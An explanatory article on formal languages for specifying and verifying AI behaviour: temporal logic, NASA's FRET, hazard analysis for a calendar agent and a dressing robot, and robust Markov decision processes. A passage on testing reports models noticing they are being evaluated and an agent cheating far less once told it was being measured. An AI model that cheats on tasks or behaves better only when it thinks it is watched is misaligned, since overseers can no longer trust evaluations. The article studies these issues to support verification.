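# Formal languages for specifying and verifying the behaviour of AI systems under uncertainty

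## What it means to specify an AI system's behaviour formally

A formal specification language is a notation with exact rules of meaning for stating what a computer system may and may not do. Because the rules are exact, a program can decide whether a given run of the system obeys the statement, and sometimes another program can prove that every possible run will. Engineers have long written such statements for aircraft controllers, chips and communication protocols. Researchers now also write them for AI systems, including robots and controllers with learned parts, and agents built on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and act by calling software tools.

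An online retailer might use a language model as a customer-service agent that can look up orders, query the warehouse and issue refunds. Its instructions include the line "do not pay before the returned item has been verified". This line is a requirement, meaning a statement in ordinary or structured language of what people want from a system. An experienced clerk could apply it, but a program that has to pass or fail each refund could not, because nearly every word has more than one reading.

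"Pay" could mean when the agent calls the payment tool or when the money reaches the customer's account days later, and store credit may or may not count. "Verified" could mean that the warehouse has scanned the parcel's label, or that somebody has opened the parcel and found the right lamp in working order. If a customer returns a lamp and a kettle and the warehouse has checked only the lamp, it is unclear whether the agent may refund both. If the parcel never arrives, one reader will take "before" to guarantee that verification will eventually happen, while another will take it to forbid payment indefinitely.

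### From a sentence to a rule a machine can check

A formal version forces somebody to choose. The choice starts with atoms, the basic yes-or-no statements from which people build everything else. Let *verified(x)* mean that the warehouse system records item *x* as opened and passed, and let *pay(x)* mean that the agent calls the payment tool for item *x*. A state is a snapshot of the facts that matter at one moment, such as whether the lamp has passed inspection. A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of the system produces. The specification, a requirement written in a language with exact rules of meaning, then reads:

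For every item *x* and every position *i* in the trace, if *pay(x)* holds at *i*, then *verified(x)* holds at some earlier position *j* < *i*.

We can now answer the kettle question (no) and the question about the parcel that never arrives (no payment, ever). Four possible runs of a single lamp show how the rule works.

| Events, in order | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Customer asks; warehouse passes the lamp; agent pays | Satisfies the rule |
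| Customer asks; agent pays; warehouse passes the lamp | Violates it, at the payment |
| Customer asks; parcel never arrives; agent never pays | Satisfies the rule |
| Customer asks; warehouse passes the lamp; agent pays; agent pays again | Satisfies the rule |

The last verdict is correct but unwelcome, because nobody specified that one inspection licenses only one payment. Verification means showing that a system satisfies a specification, relative to a model, so an agent that pays twice can pass. Validation means finding out whether the specification matches what people meant and whether the model matches the world. In this case, validation requires a person to look at the double payment and object to it.

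*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) divides an agent's specification into an abstract model of its runs, a logic, and a set of atoms, and points out where ordinary software practice no longer applies. An atom may have no fixed procedure for evaluating it. Whether food is "rotten" may depend on the judgement of a fallible model, and so may *verified(x)* if the retailer accepts photographs. The specifier must also choose which events the trace records and when. In one example, an agent acquires a resource and hands the work to a sub-agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire the resource twice without a release in between. The same run can obey or break the rule depending on whether the trace records the release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. A trace that records only the reading and sending of emails cannot reveal that an agent leaked a password between the two.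 One remedy the paper suggests is to forbid whatever the specification does not expressly allow.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call the refund rule a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. Formally, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace that satisfies it. Paying a refund for an unchecked lamp violates the rule in this way, because inspecting the lamp later does not undo the payment.

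A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer whose item passes inspection eventually gets the money. No finite record can show a violation, because the payment may still come later. Formally, every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave safety and liveness their standard mathematical treatment and proved that every property of single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

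The distinction matters in practice because a retailer that specifies only prohibitions could get an agent that obeys them all by refusing every refund. Adding a deadline helps, because "pays within 14 days of inspection" is a safety property whose violation is known by day 15. It also helps that most agent tasks end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judges it by rules for finite traces, under which "eventually" means "before the run is over". It counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly and satisfies the safety property throughout.

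### Outputs, outcomes and the three-part scheme

The atoms so far concern things that software can record, which is enough for many useful rules. The agent in *LedgerAgent* (2026) works under a retail policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. When a customer asks for the money on a Mastercard instead, a program compares the proposed destination with the payment history in the order record, stops the call before it executes and returns the reason. The agent explains the policy, the customer agrees to the original gift card, and the second attempt goes through. The program only checks whether the destination is on a list, so no language model has to interpret any prose.

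Suppose, though, that the retailer's real worry is losing money on goods that never came back. That outcome also depends on scanners that misread labels, staff who skip inspections, and customers who put something else in the lamp's box, so nobody can establish anything about it from the agent's outputs alone. Doing so requires an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions. It specifies which states may follow each action and, where known, with what probability. Much of the literature calls this a "world model".

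Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while the properties people care about often relate inputs to outcomes. Their position paper proposes a general programme with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. ("Safety" here has the broad sense usual in AI, covering the most important requirements of any kind.) A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and it must include both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty for which nobody can justify assigning probabilities. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ideally the guarantee is a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the property and is much easier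 to check than to find.

The paper grades the specification, the verifier and the world model by level, so the scheme is less all-or-nothing than its name suggests. A refund rule written in the agent's instructions for the model to interpret is a specification of level 2 out of 7. The hand-written ordering rule above is level 3, and level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing, at level 1, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read, at level 10. According to the paper, strong guarantees begin at level 8. World models range from none at all, through opaque trained simulators and models that human experts have audited, to formally verified abstractions of physical law. The highest level again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible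 world. A program that blocks the payment tool until the warehouse record shows a pass comes close to that level for the ordering rule, since the rule then holds whatever customers and warehouse staff do, but the program does not help with the brick in the box.

The guarantee is relative to the world model, a serious qualification that the authors quantify. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

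The parts of this scheme are much older than the agents. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed that programmers reason about running programs in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" for statements about traces. In the early 1980s computer scientists built the first model checkers, programs that search every state of a finite model for a violation. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic for stating that an event has at most a given chance of happening. Researchers turned to neural networks in the 2010s and to tool-using agents within the past few years. The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a keyword, "before", for stating which tool calls and conditions must precede a retail agent's next action. Barke and Murali's typical agent specifications include the rule that an agent must authenticate a customer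 before retrieving that customer's order, and the logic they assign to it is essentially Pnueli's.

### Why not just write good instructions and test?

The retailer could instead write careful instructions in English and test the agent on several thousand sample conversations, which is roughly what most developers do.

Tests cover only a sample of a system's behaviour. If 3,000 independent test conversations produce no wrongful payment, standard statistics give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. At a million refunds a year, that rate would still allow a thousand wrongful payments. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is slightly generous (the 95% bound is about three in a million), and, as they add, it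 holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may grow more aggressive around a car they know to be cautious, and customers who discover that an agent accepts photographs will send them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users got around its precautions within a day.

A newer difficulty is that an AI system may detect that it is being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. In one pre-release test that AISI reported, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

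The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, which is less alarming than the reverse. Telling a model that it was being tested had little effect, but telling it the purpose of the test had a large one, improving its behaviour if the stated purpose was right and worsening it if it was wrong. A small forum experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, stating that the environment measured agent behaviour, and the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls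 the result very tentative. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this shifts behaviour.

Whatever the direction of the effect, applying a test score to real use now requires further argument. A program that withholds a payment until the warehouse record shows a pass avoids this problem because it works the same way whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test.

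Still, the case for English and testing is strong, and people who work on formal methods concede much of it. Barke and Murali write that anyone who only wants to convey a property can use plain English, and that anyone who knows how to check it can program the check directly. In their view, a logic adds automated deduction, known computational complexity for deciding whether a property holds, and ways of combining specifications. They also accept that some harms are hard to state formally, such as the generation of "graphic" images, because the meaning of "graphic" varies between cultures. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software require highly specialised labour, and that a specification forbidding a chatbot to give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world.

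Tests already find real faults across a wide range of cases. Dantas and colleagues cite a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases, a range no formal method could have covered, on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%. No formal approach in the 38 studies they reviewed combines sound and complete verdicts with scale, a reliable link to what people intended, and an agent that still completes its tasks. They give the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. Frontier developers also rely on empirical methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, each with acknowledged limitations.

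The choice looks less stark when each rule is considered separately. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the runs of agents, lists eight rules in plain English for a refund agent. The agent must verify who the customer is before acting on the order, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. These rules concern the order of tool calls and the equality of two numbers. A few lines of formal specification over the tool log would cover them for every run, so there is little reason to leave them to a model's reading of its instructions. The eighth rule, that the agent's reply may assert only what its observations support, requires a person or a model to read the reply.

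## Turning goals and hazards into precise requirements

Someone has to decide which rules a system needs before anyone can write them formally. Safety engineers usually start by listing hazards, which are system conditions that can lead to a loss such as an injury or a leaked secret. They then work out which behaviours would cause these hazards and write requirements to prevent those behaviours.

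*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language-model agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list and change events and send emails. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it notifies the user's colleagues.

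The method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in aviation and elsewhere use to find accidents that arise when parts that each work properly interact. The analyst lists the people affected, here the user and the other attendees, and what each of them values. Each value then becomes a possible loss. The user could lose privacy through a leak, and attendees could lose timely news through delay. The analyst asks which behaviours could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes the requirements. The two requirements here are that notification emails must contain only essential details and nothing private unless the user authorises it, and that the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about a change.

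The formal versions replace "promptly" and "private" with things that software can record. After each change to an event, the agent's next action must be to email every attendee once. Every detail of an event is private from people who are not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A colleague who attends the meeting but not the appointment therefore cannot receive the appointment's title, and nobody has to judge whether the title is embarrassing. The privacy rule is cruder than the requirement, since it also stops the agent from mentioning a harmless lunch to someone who isn't attending it. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in return for a guarantee. They also restrict their proposal to narrow agents, because a general-purpose assistant's wide scope makes precise requirements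 hard to state.

In a full STPA, analysts check whether each command in a system could cause harm if it is given, withheld, mistimed, or stopped too early or too late. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies this method to an AI tool that assists with hazard analysis. The hazards it finds include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while validation errors remain open. The analysis produced 29 principles, each enforced at a specific point in the code. Looking for such a point is a quick way to check whether a requirement is ready to be written in a formal language.

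### From an English sentence to a formula

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH, which the tool translates into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRETISH to requirements with probabilities. A sentence now has seven fields, but only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory.

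| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies (if blank, the whole run) | `in auto_takeoff_mode` |
| Condition | What triggers the obligation | `whenever incursion` |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | `RunwayIntrusionDetector` |
| Shall | That this is an obligation | `shall` |
| Probability | A lower or upper bound on the chance of the timed response | `with probability > 0.9999` |
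| Timing | When the response must hold (if blank, eventually) | `within 10 ticks` |
| Response | The yes-or-no expression that must become true | `satisfy incursionDetected` |

The aerospace group RTX supplied 21 requirements for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands itself using partly learned sensors. In one of them, whenever something intrudes on the runway, the detector must notice it before 10 time units with a probability above 99.99%. With *incursion* as the atom for an intrusion, the FRETISH sentence is:

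`whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected`

FRET builds the formula from the inside out. The timing field gives `F<=10 incursionDetected`, where F means "eventually" and the bound limits it to ten steps. The probability field wraps this in `P>0.9999[...]`. The word "whenever" adds G, "always", and an implication. The scope is blank and adds nothing. An outer operator then requires the whole statement to hold with probability 1:

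`P>=1 [ G ( incursion => P>0.9999 [ F<=10 incursionDetected ] ) ]`

Small changes in wording can change what a requirement means. "Before 10 time units" might exclude the tenth step, which the formula includes. FRETISH also distinguishes "whenever", which renews the obligation at every step while the condition holds, from "upon", which creates it only when the condition becomes true. Suppose a truck sits on the runway for 30 steps and the detector reliably raises a one-step alarm at step 3. This satisfies the "upon" version but violates the "whenever" version, because the truck is still there at step 4 and no further alarm follows.

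The probability field goes just before the timing, so that the bound applies after each incursion. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting it at the front, where it would apply to the whole sentence. But with that placement, if incursions occurred in one run out of 100,000, a detector that never worked would pass, because 99.999% of runs would contain nothing to detect.

The tool cannot correct errors in the English requirements. Another RTX requirement specifies detection with a probability greater than "0.99%", which, read literally, is less than one in a hundred. The FRETISH version uses 0.9999, so someone evidently knew the intended value.

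### Checking the translation

Mavridou and colleagues proved that their translation procedure always finishes and produces a grammatical formula. Because a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning, they tested meaning separately, across all 560 combinations of field types that FRET now supports. One program generated small random Markov chains, models in which the next state is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A second program, the oracle, listed every path through a chain and worked out from the definitions of the fields whether the requirement should hold. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then evaluated the generated formula on the same chain, and any disagreement indicated a mistake.

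The team ran more than 7,000 such models, which is extensive but not exhaustive. The tests exposed an error in the translation of requirements that apply only in a particular mode, such as automatic take-off. An early version imposed the requirement only if the mode eventually ended, so a run that stayed in the mode for ever did not have to meet it. The faulty and corrected formulas look very alike, and the researchers say a human reviewer could easily have missed the difference.

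The extended language could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements from the literature, a public benchmark and RTX. This result somewhat overstates the tool's coverage, because the researchers left out requirements that its target logic cannot express, such as those about long-run averages or accumulated costs. Most of the failures involved time limits that FRET does not support, as in the requirement that a queue is unlikely to fill up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. Even with a partner who already knew formal logic, it took about 30 hours of discussion over several months to agree that the 21 RTX formulas matched the engineers' intentions.

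### A robot that helps people dress

Robot-assisted dressing illustrates the whole process of turning hazards into formulas. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-armed robot that helps a person into a jacket or surgical gown. Factory safety standards mostly aim to prevent contact between robots and people, which doesn't work for dressing because the robot has to touch the person.

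The team used STPA to analyse mistakes by the user and found 41 hazards. For mistakes by the robot, they drew a flowchart of its actions and applied five guide words at each point: omission, commission, early, late and value (a wrong value). This produced another 105 hazards. The serious hazards included users losing their balance, getting tangled in the garment, blocking the robot's arm or changing their minds halfway. A second researcher then looked for gaps and found several, including injuries to nearby pets or relatives and the possibility that too much help makes a person dependent. The scenarios were also simplified, so the developers of a later system watched people dress other people and refined the requirements accordingly (*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, 2025).

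Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated the 146 English requirements derived from these hazards into FRETISH over ten weeks, with about ten hours of clarification from an expert on the robot. Every requirement received some formal version, giving 117 distinct formal requirements. They had to split some of the English requirements. One about a user who obstructs the robot's path became three, covering a pause with a reminder to keep still, an alert when the user leaves the robot's range, and an emergency stop. The pause requirement was identical to one from another part of the hazard analysis, so they merged the two. About 70% of the final requirements use the timing "immediately" or "before".

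| Requirement, in short | Key part of the FRETISH version | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on losing track of the user | `immediately satisfy motion_stopped` | "Immediately" means the same step of the model, not zero delay in the motors |
| Correct problems in a timely manner | `within 30 seconds` | The expert chose 30 seconds; another "timely" became 5 ticks |
| Finish only when the dressing is correct | `before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed` | What counts as correct remains open |
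| Detect possible collisions with high accuracy | `with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected` | The expert chose 0.9 |

The collision requirement has a flaw that the study does not mention. Its formula contains `P>=0.9[collision_detected]`, but `collision_detected` concerns only the current state, where it is either true or false. Its probability is therefore 1 or 0, and the formula requires the robot to detect every possible collision. Mavridou and colleagues had rejected one position for the probability field because it also reduced probabilities to 1 or 0, and the timing "immediately" reintroduces the problem. Requiring detection at the next time step would have kept the 0.9 meaningful.

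Formalisation also exposed a contradiction. FRET can check realisability, which is whether any system could satisfy all the requirements at once. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm a command immediately whenever the command was ambiguous or risky. Under two others, if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy, it had to use several communication channels before confirming. The robot cannot do both when it receives a risky command in a noisy room. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a revision but do not report whether it removed every conflict. The checker ignores probabilities and timed out on several groups of requirements. It also repeatedly found that the robot's starting state was underspecified.

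Other parts of the requirements could not be formalised at all. "Listen for the user's speech during audio feedback" and "stop the audio feedback when the user speaks" became the same FRETISH sentence, which lost the duty to listen. The expert explained that a "correct" value must also be "valid" and "accurate", but FRET cannot express such relations between atoms. Making the rules precise also did not show whether they were wise. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had warned that an emergency stop can itself hurt somebody who is halfway into a sleeve or leaning on the robot for balance, which is a reason to reconsider the rule that the robot stop whenever it loses track of the user.

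### Choosing the atoms and the log

In several of these requirements, an atom still contains the vague word. For example, the formula containing the atom `appropriate_user_input_requested` is exact, but "appropriate" is as vague as before. Much of the work of specification is therefore deciding what each atom refers to.

One choice is whether an atom describes an event or a state. In the runway example, *incursionDetected* could mean that the alarm sounds at this step (an event) or that the detector has detected the current incursion (a state). If it is a state, the atom stays true after step 3, and the detector that failed the "whenever" rule now passes it.

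Barke and Murali observe that states suit rules about permissions, file access or the number of sub-agents allowed, and that good tools exist for them. States work less well when several sub-agents rewrite a code repository in different orders, because there may be no single description of the repository that holds throughout. It is then easier to write rules about a log of the changes each sub-agent commits. However, the verdict can depend on when the log records a release, as with the resource that an agent handed to a sub-agent. The two logs below are both reasonable records of one run in which a parent agent hands a file to a helper. The rule is that no agent may acquire the file twice without a release in between.

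| Step | Parent's release logged at handover | Parent's release logged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent acquires file | Parent acquires file |
| 2 | Parent releases file | Helper acquires file |
| 3 | Helper acquires file | Helper releases file |
| 4 | Helper releases file | Parent releases file |
| Verdict | Satisfies the rule | Violates it at step 2 |

Barke and Murali conclude that engineers must define the mapping from runs to logs as carefully as the rule itself. In this case, engineers could add a "hand over" event, which transfers the file without a release.

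### Atoms that a model has to judge

Some atoms don't correspond to any sensor or database field. A self-driving car might have to yield before turning at a busy intersection, but "busy" means something different at rush hour than at 2 a.m., and in a city than in a village. Developers can ask a language model to judge the atom directly or to write a short program that computes it. Barke and Murali say such atoms take little effort to evaluate but are difficult to trust.

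If a model judges "busy" correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one misjudgement over 50 intersections is about 64%. A proof that the car always yields when the atom is true does not reduce that chance. Barke and Murali suggest giving the atom a probability or a degree of confidence, or treating it as a conclusion that later evidence can overturn. They also suggest recording relations between atoms, so that a kitchen robot could not classify the same fish as both rotten and safe to eat. They know of no general framework that does all this.

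A measurable substitute, such as twelve vehicles a minute, removes the need for judgement. However, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks a concept well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. It is often better to write the rule for the whole system. Engineers can state how far a car must stay from any solid object, even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

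### Where a number such as 1% comes from

When atoms can be wrong and environments vary, many requirements need a threshold. A threshold such as "at most 1%" must specify what the percentage is measured against. If a retailer makes a million refunds a year, allowing 1% of refunds to be wrongful means allowing 10,000 wrongful payments. The retailer can set the threshold itself by weighing the losses against the cost of more checks, since most of the money at stake is its own.

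For injury and death, older industries instead start from a figure set for the whole system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the aviation standard, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can divide the allowed risk among components. If runway incursions happened once in 100,000 flight-hours and every undetected incursion destroyed the aircraft, a detector that missed one in 10,000 would use up the entire one-in-a-billion allowance.

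Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use instead capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider it more principled to state directly how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. But estimating such a likelihood is much harder than testing for an ability.

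*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can settle acceptable failure rates, and that regulators must organise public deliberation, which no major jurisdiction had yet done. AI is also now used in areas such as emergency response and clinical triage, where people used to act on instinct and left no accident record from which to derive a rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, scored one developer at 0% for consulting the public or regulators on how much risk to tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues also want collective deliberation to set the criteria, possibly as a curve showing how many times a year society will tolerate harms of each size. A call from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) sought tools to help diverse groups deliberate about specifications and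 risk thresholds, and ARIA is funding six teams in economics, law, philosophy and other fields.

By that standard, the dressing robot's figure of 0.9 has a weak basis. It came from an expert's experience in the laboratory. Under its intended reading, it allows the robot to miss one in ten possible collisions. The people the robot will dress have a better claim to choose the figure.

### How much of a requirement is formal

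Dalrymple and colleagues' full scale of specifications has eight levels. The examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Form of the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A robot released without stated limits |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Carers watch the robot and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | "Keep private matters out of emails" in an agent's prompt |
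| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | An email to every attendee after each calendar change |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with learned components for some concepts | Yield at intersections that a vision model classifies as busy |
| 5 | Rules composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit | AI-drafted rules for each stage of dressing, all checked by experts |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full formal account of safe dressing, pets and relatives included |
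| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context | No example exists |

The levels rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, which is not quite the same as ranking them by formality. A level 3 rule may be entirely formal but cover very little, while a level 4 rule covers more by relying on a component that can err. One system can also have rules at several levels. The calendar agent's privacy rule is at level 3 if software can trace where each piece of text came from, but at level 4 if a model has to decide whether a sentence in an email derives from a private event. The dressing robot's collision rule looks like level 3 as written, but it is at level 4 if a learned vision system decides when a collision is possible.

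## Modelling an environment that is only partly known

A retailer that wants to know how often it will refund customers for goods they never returned needs an environment model. The person writing the model will know some of the relevant probabilities exactly, some roughly and some not at all.

### Chance, uncertain probabilities and free choices

Suppose the warehouse uses a random number generator to pick one returned parcel in ten for a second inspection. Nobody can predict which parcels it will pick, but the retailer knows the probability exactly, having set it. The retailer does not know exactly how often a tired inspector passes a broken lamp. Its records might put the rate between 1% and 4%, and more records would narrow that range. Customers who return a brick instead of a lamp may change what they send if they find out how the retailer inspects parcels, so last year's frequency of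 bricks is a poor guide.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Suilen, Badings and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric if it is inherent in the system, like the random draw, and epistemic if more data would reduce it, like the inspector's error rate. When nobody can justify any probability, the uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Models usually represent it as a nondeterministic choice, which has no probabilities attached, so a guarantee must hold whichever option is chosen.

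Partial observation can complicate any of these cases. The agent never sees the lamp. It sees a warehouse record, which may be wrong.

| What the modeller faces | Refund example | What the modelling language must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with known probabilities | Random choice of parcels for a second inspection | Probability distributions over the next state |
| Probabilities known only roughly | How often an inspector passes a broken lamp | Sets of distributions, and a way to state that two steps share one unknown number |
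| Choices with no justified probability | A customer packs a brick | Unweighted choices, and rules about what the chooser knows at the time |
| Partial observation | The agent reads the record but cannot see the lamp | Observations kept separate from states, and decisions that depend only on observations |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research on such a language, asks for models that combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality (the possibility that a process has no defined result). It counts a system as correct only if every model in a whole class, not just a single best guess about the environment, puts the probability of harm below a limit set by society.

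### The refund agent as a Markov chain

A small model of the refund agent needs four states: *request*, *verified*, *paid correctly* and *paid wrongly*. The numbers below are invented. Each step is one round of handling, and both paid states are final.

| From | To | Single number | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *request* | *verified* | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| *request* | *paid wrongly* | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
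| *request* | *request* (no result yet) | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| *verified* | *paid correctly* | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| *verified* | *request* (for example, a disputed record) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a single probability for each transition, this model is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the chance of ever reaching *paid wrongly*. The next state depends only on the current one, so a customer's tenth round in *request* carries the same 1% risk as the first. This assumption fails if the language model is more likely to pay wrongly when a customer persists. The modeller could fix this by splitting *request* into "first round", "second round" and so on, but that adds more states and more probabilities to estimate.

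The intervals describe many chains at once. Not every combination of values is allowed, because the three probabilities leaving *request* must add up to 1. For example, 0.97, 0.015 and 0.02 are excluded because they add up to 1.005. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) represents each distribution over three outcomes as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one outcome. An imprecise probability is a region of the triangle. For the refund agent, the region is a small hexagon. It is convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed distributions is also allowed. A convex set of distributions is called a credal set.

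In the language of PRISM, the model checker that tested the FRET translations, the whole credal set takes one line, with the states numbered from 0 in the order listed above:

`[] s=0 -> [0.93,0.97]:(s'=1) + [0.005,0.015]:(s'=3) + [0.02,0.06]:(s'=0);`

Suilen and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding the worst distribution in the set. It starts from the three lower bounds, which add up to 0.955, and then distributes the remaining 0.045. It first gives as much as possible to the worst outcome, which raises *paid wrongly* to 0.015. The other 0.035 goes to the next worst outcome, which raises the chance of staying in *request* to 0.055. *Verified* keeps its minimum of 0.93. Distributing the 0.045 in the opposite order gives the most favourable distribution, in which *verified* has 0.97 and *paid wrongly* has 0.005.

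### Decisions, and an opponent called nature

The chain mixes the agent's behaviour with the world's. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial distribution, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. In the state *request*, the refund agent might wait for the warehouse or accept a photograph, and each action would have its own row of probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may involve randomness, though Grand-Clément points out that a random choice of medical treatment, for instance, is hard to explain to practitioners. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

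A robust MDP replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of possible tables. The most common kind is the interval MDP, which puts a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. Researchers treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the probabilities from the set that are worst for the agent. If the agent meets its specification against nature, it does so for every table in the set.

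The worst case depends on whether the model links its unknown probabilities. If the same inspector checks lamps and kettles, the unknown error rate is presumably similar for both. Separate intervals ignore this link, so the worst case may be an inspector who is careless only with the item for which errors do more harm. The resulting guarantee is still valid but more pessimistic than the facts require. Models without such links are called rectangular, and researchers favour them for computational reasons. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the set of tables is convex and rectangular, but is NP-hard in general if links between states remain (no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently).

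The expected reward an agent can secure can also depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In one small example from the survey, the agent can secure 75 if nature must choose without seeing the action, but only 55 if nature sees it first. Models also differ in whether nature must keep its choice when the agent returns to the same state. This makes no difference for many rectangular problems, but it can under partial observation.

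Sometimes the unknown is a fixed fact. For example, a customer may be honest or a fraudster throughout a conversation, and a multi-environment MDP represents this with one table for each possibility. The best policy may then need memory, because earlier messages are evidence about which kind of customer the agent is dealing with. If the modeller also knows how likely each possibility is, planning for the worst one may be needlessly cautious. Suilen and colleagues use the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. Historical records give a distribution over weather conditions, so it is more useful to ask how likely the drone is to fly safely on a random day. That probability depends on whether the drone can check the weather before choosing its route or needs one route for all conditions.

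### Why people often get no probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and add that such a model would itself be a form of artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, any of which may involve chance, and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. An auditor can read a rule such as "the customer may send any message at any time but cannot write to the warehouse record" and judge whether it is true, but cannot do the same with a neural network that predicts messages.

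Nondeterminism is also suited to modelling people who adapt, because a guarantee that covers every possible photograph does not depend on how many fraudsters there are or what they have learned about the agent. But if the model also lets warehouse staff do anything, they may never inspect a parcel, and no agent can guarantee that honest customers get their money. The modeller has to rule out some behaviours, for example by assuming that staff inspect each parcel within ten days, and each such assumption could be false.

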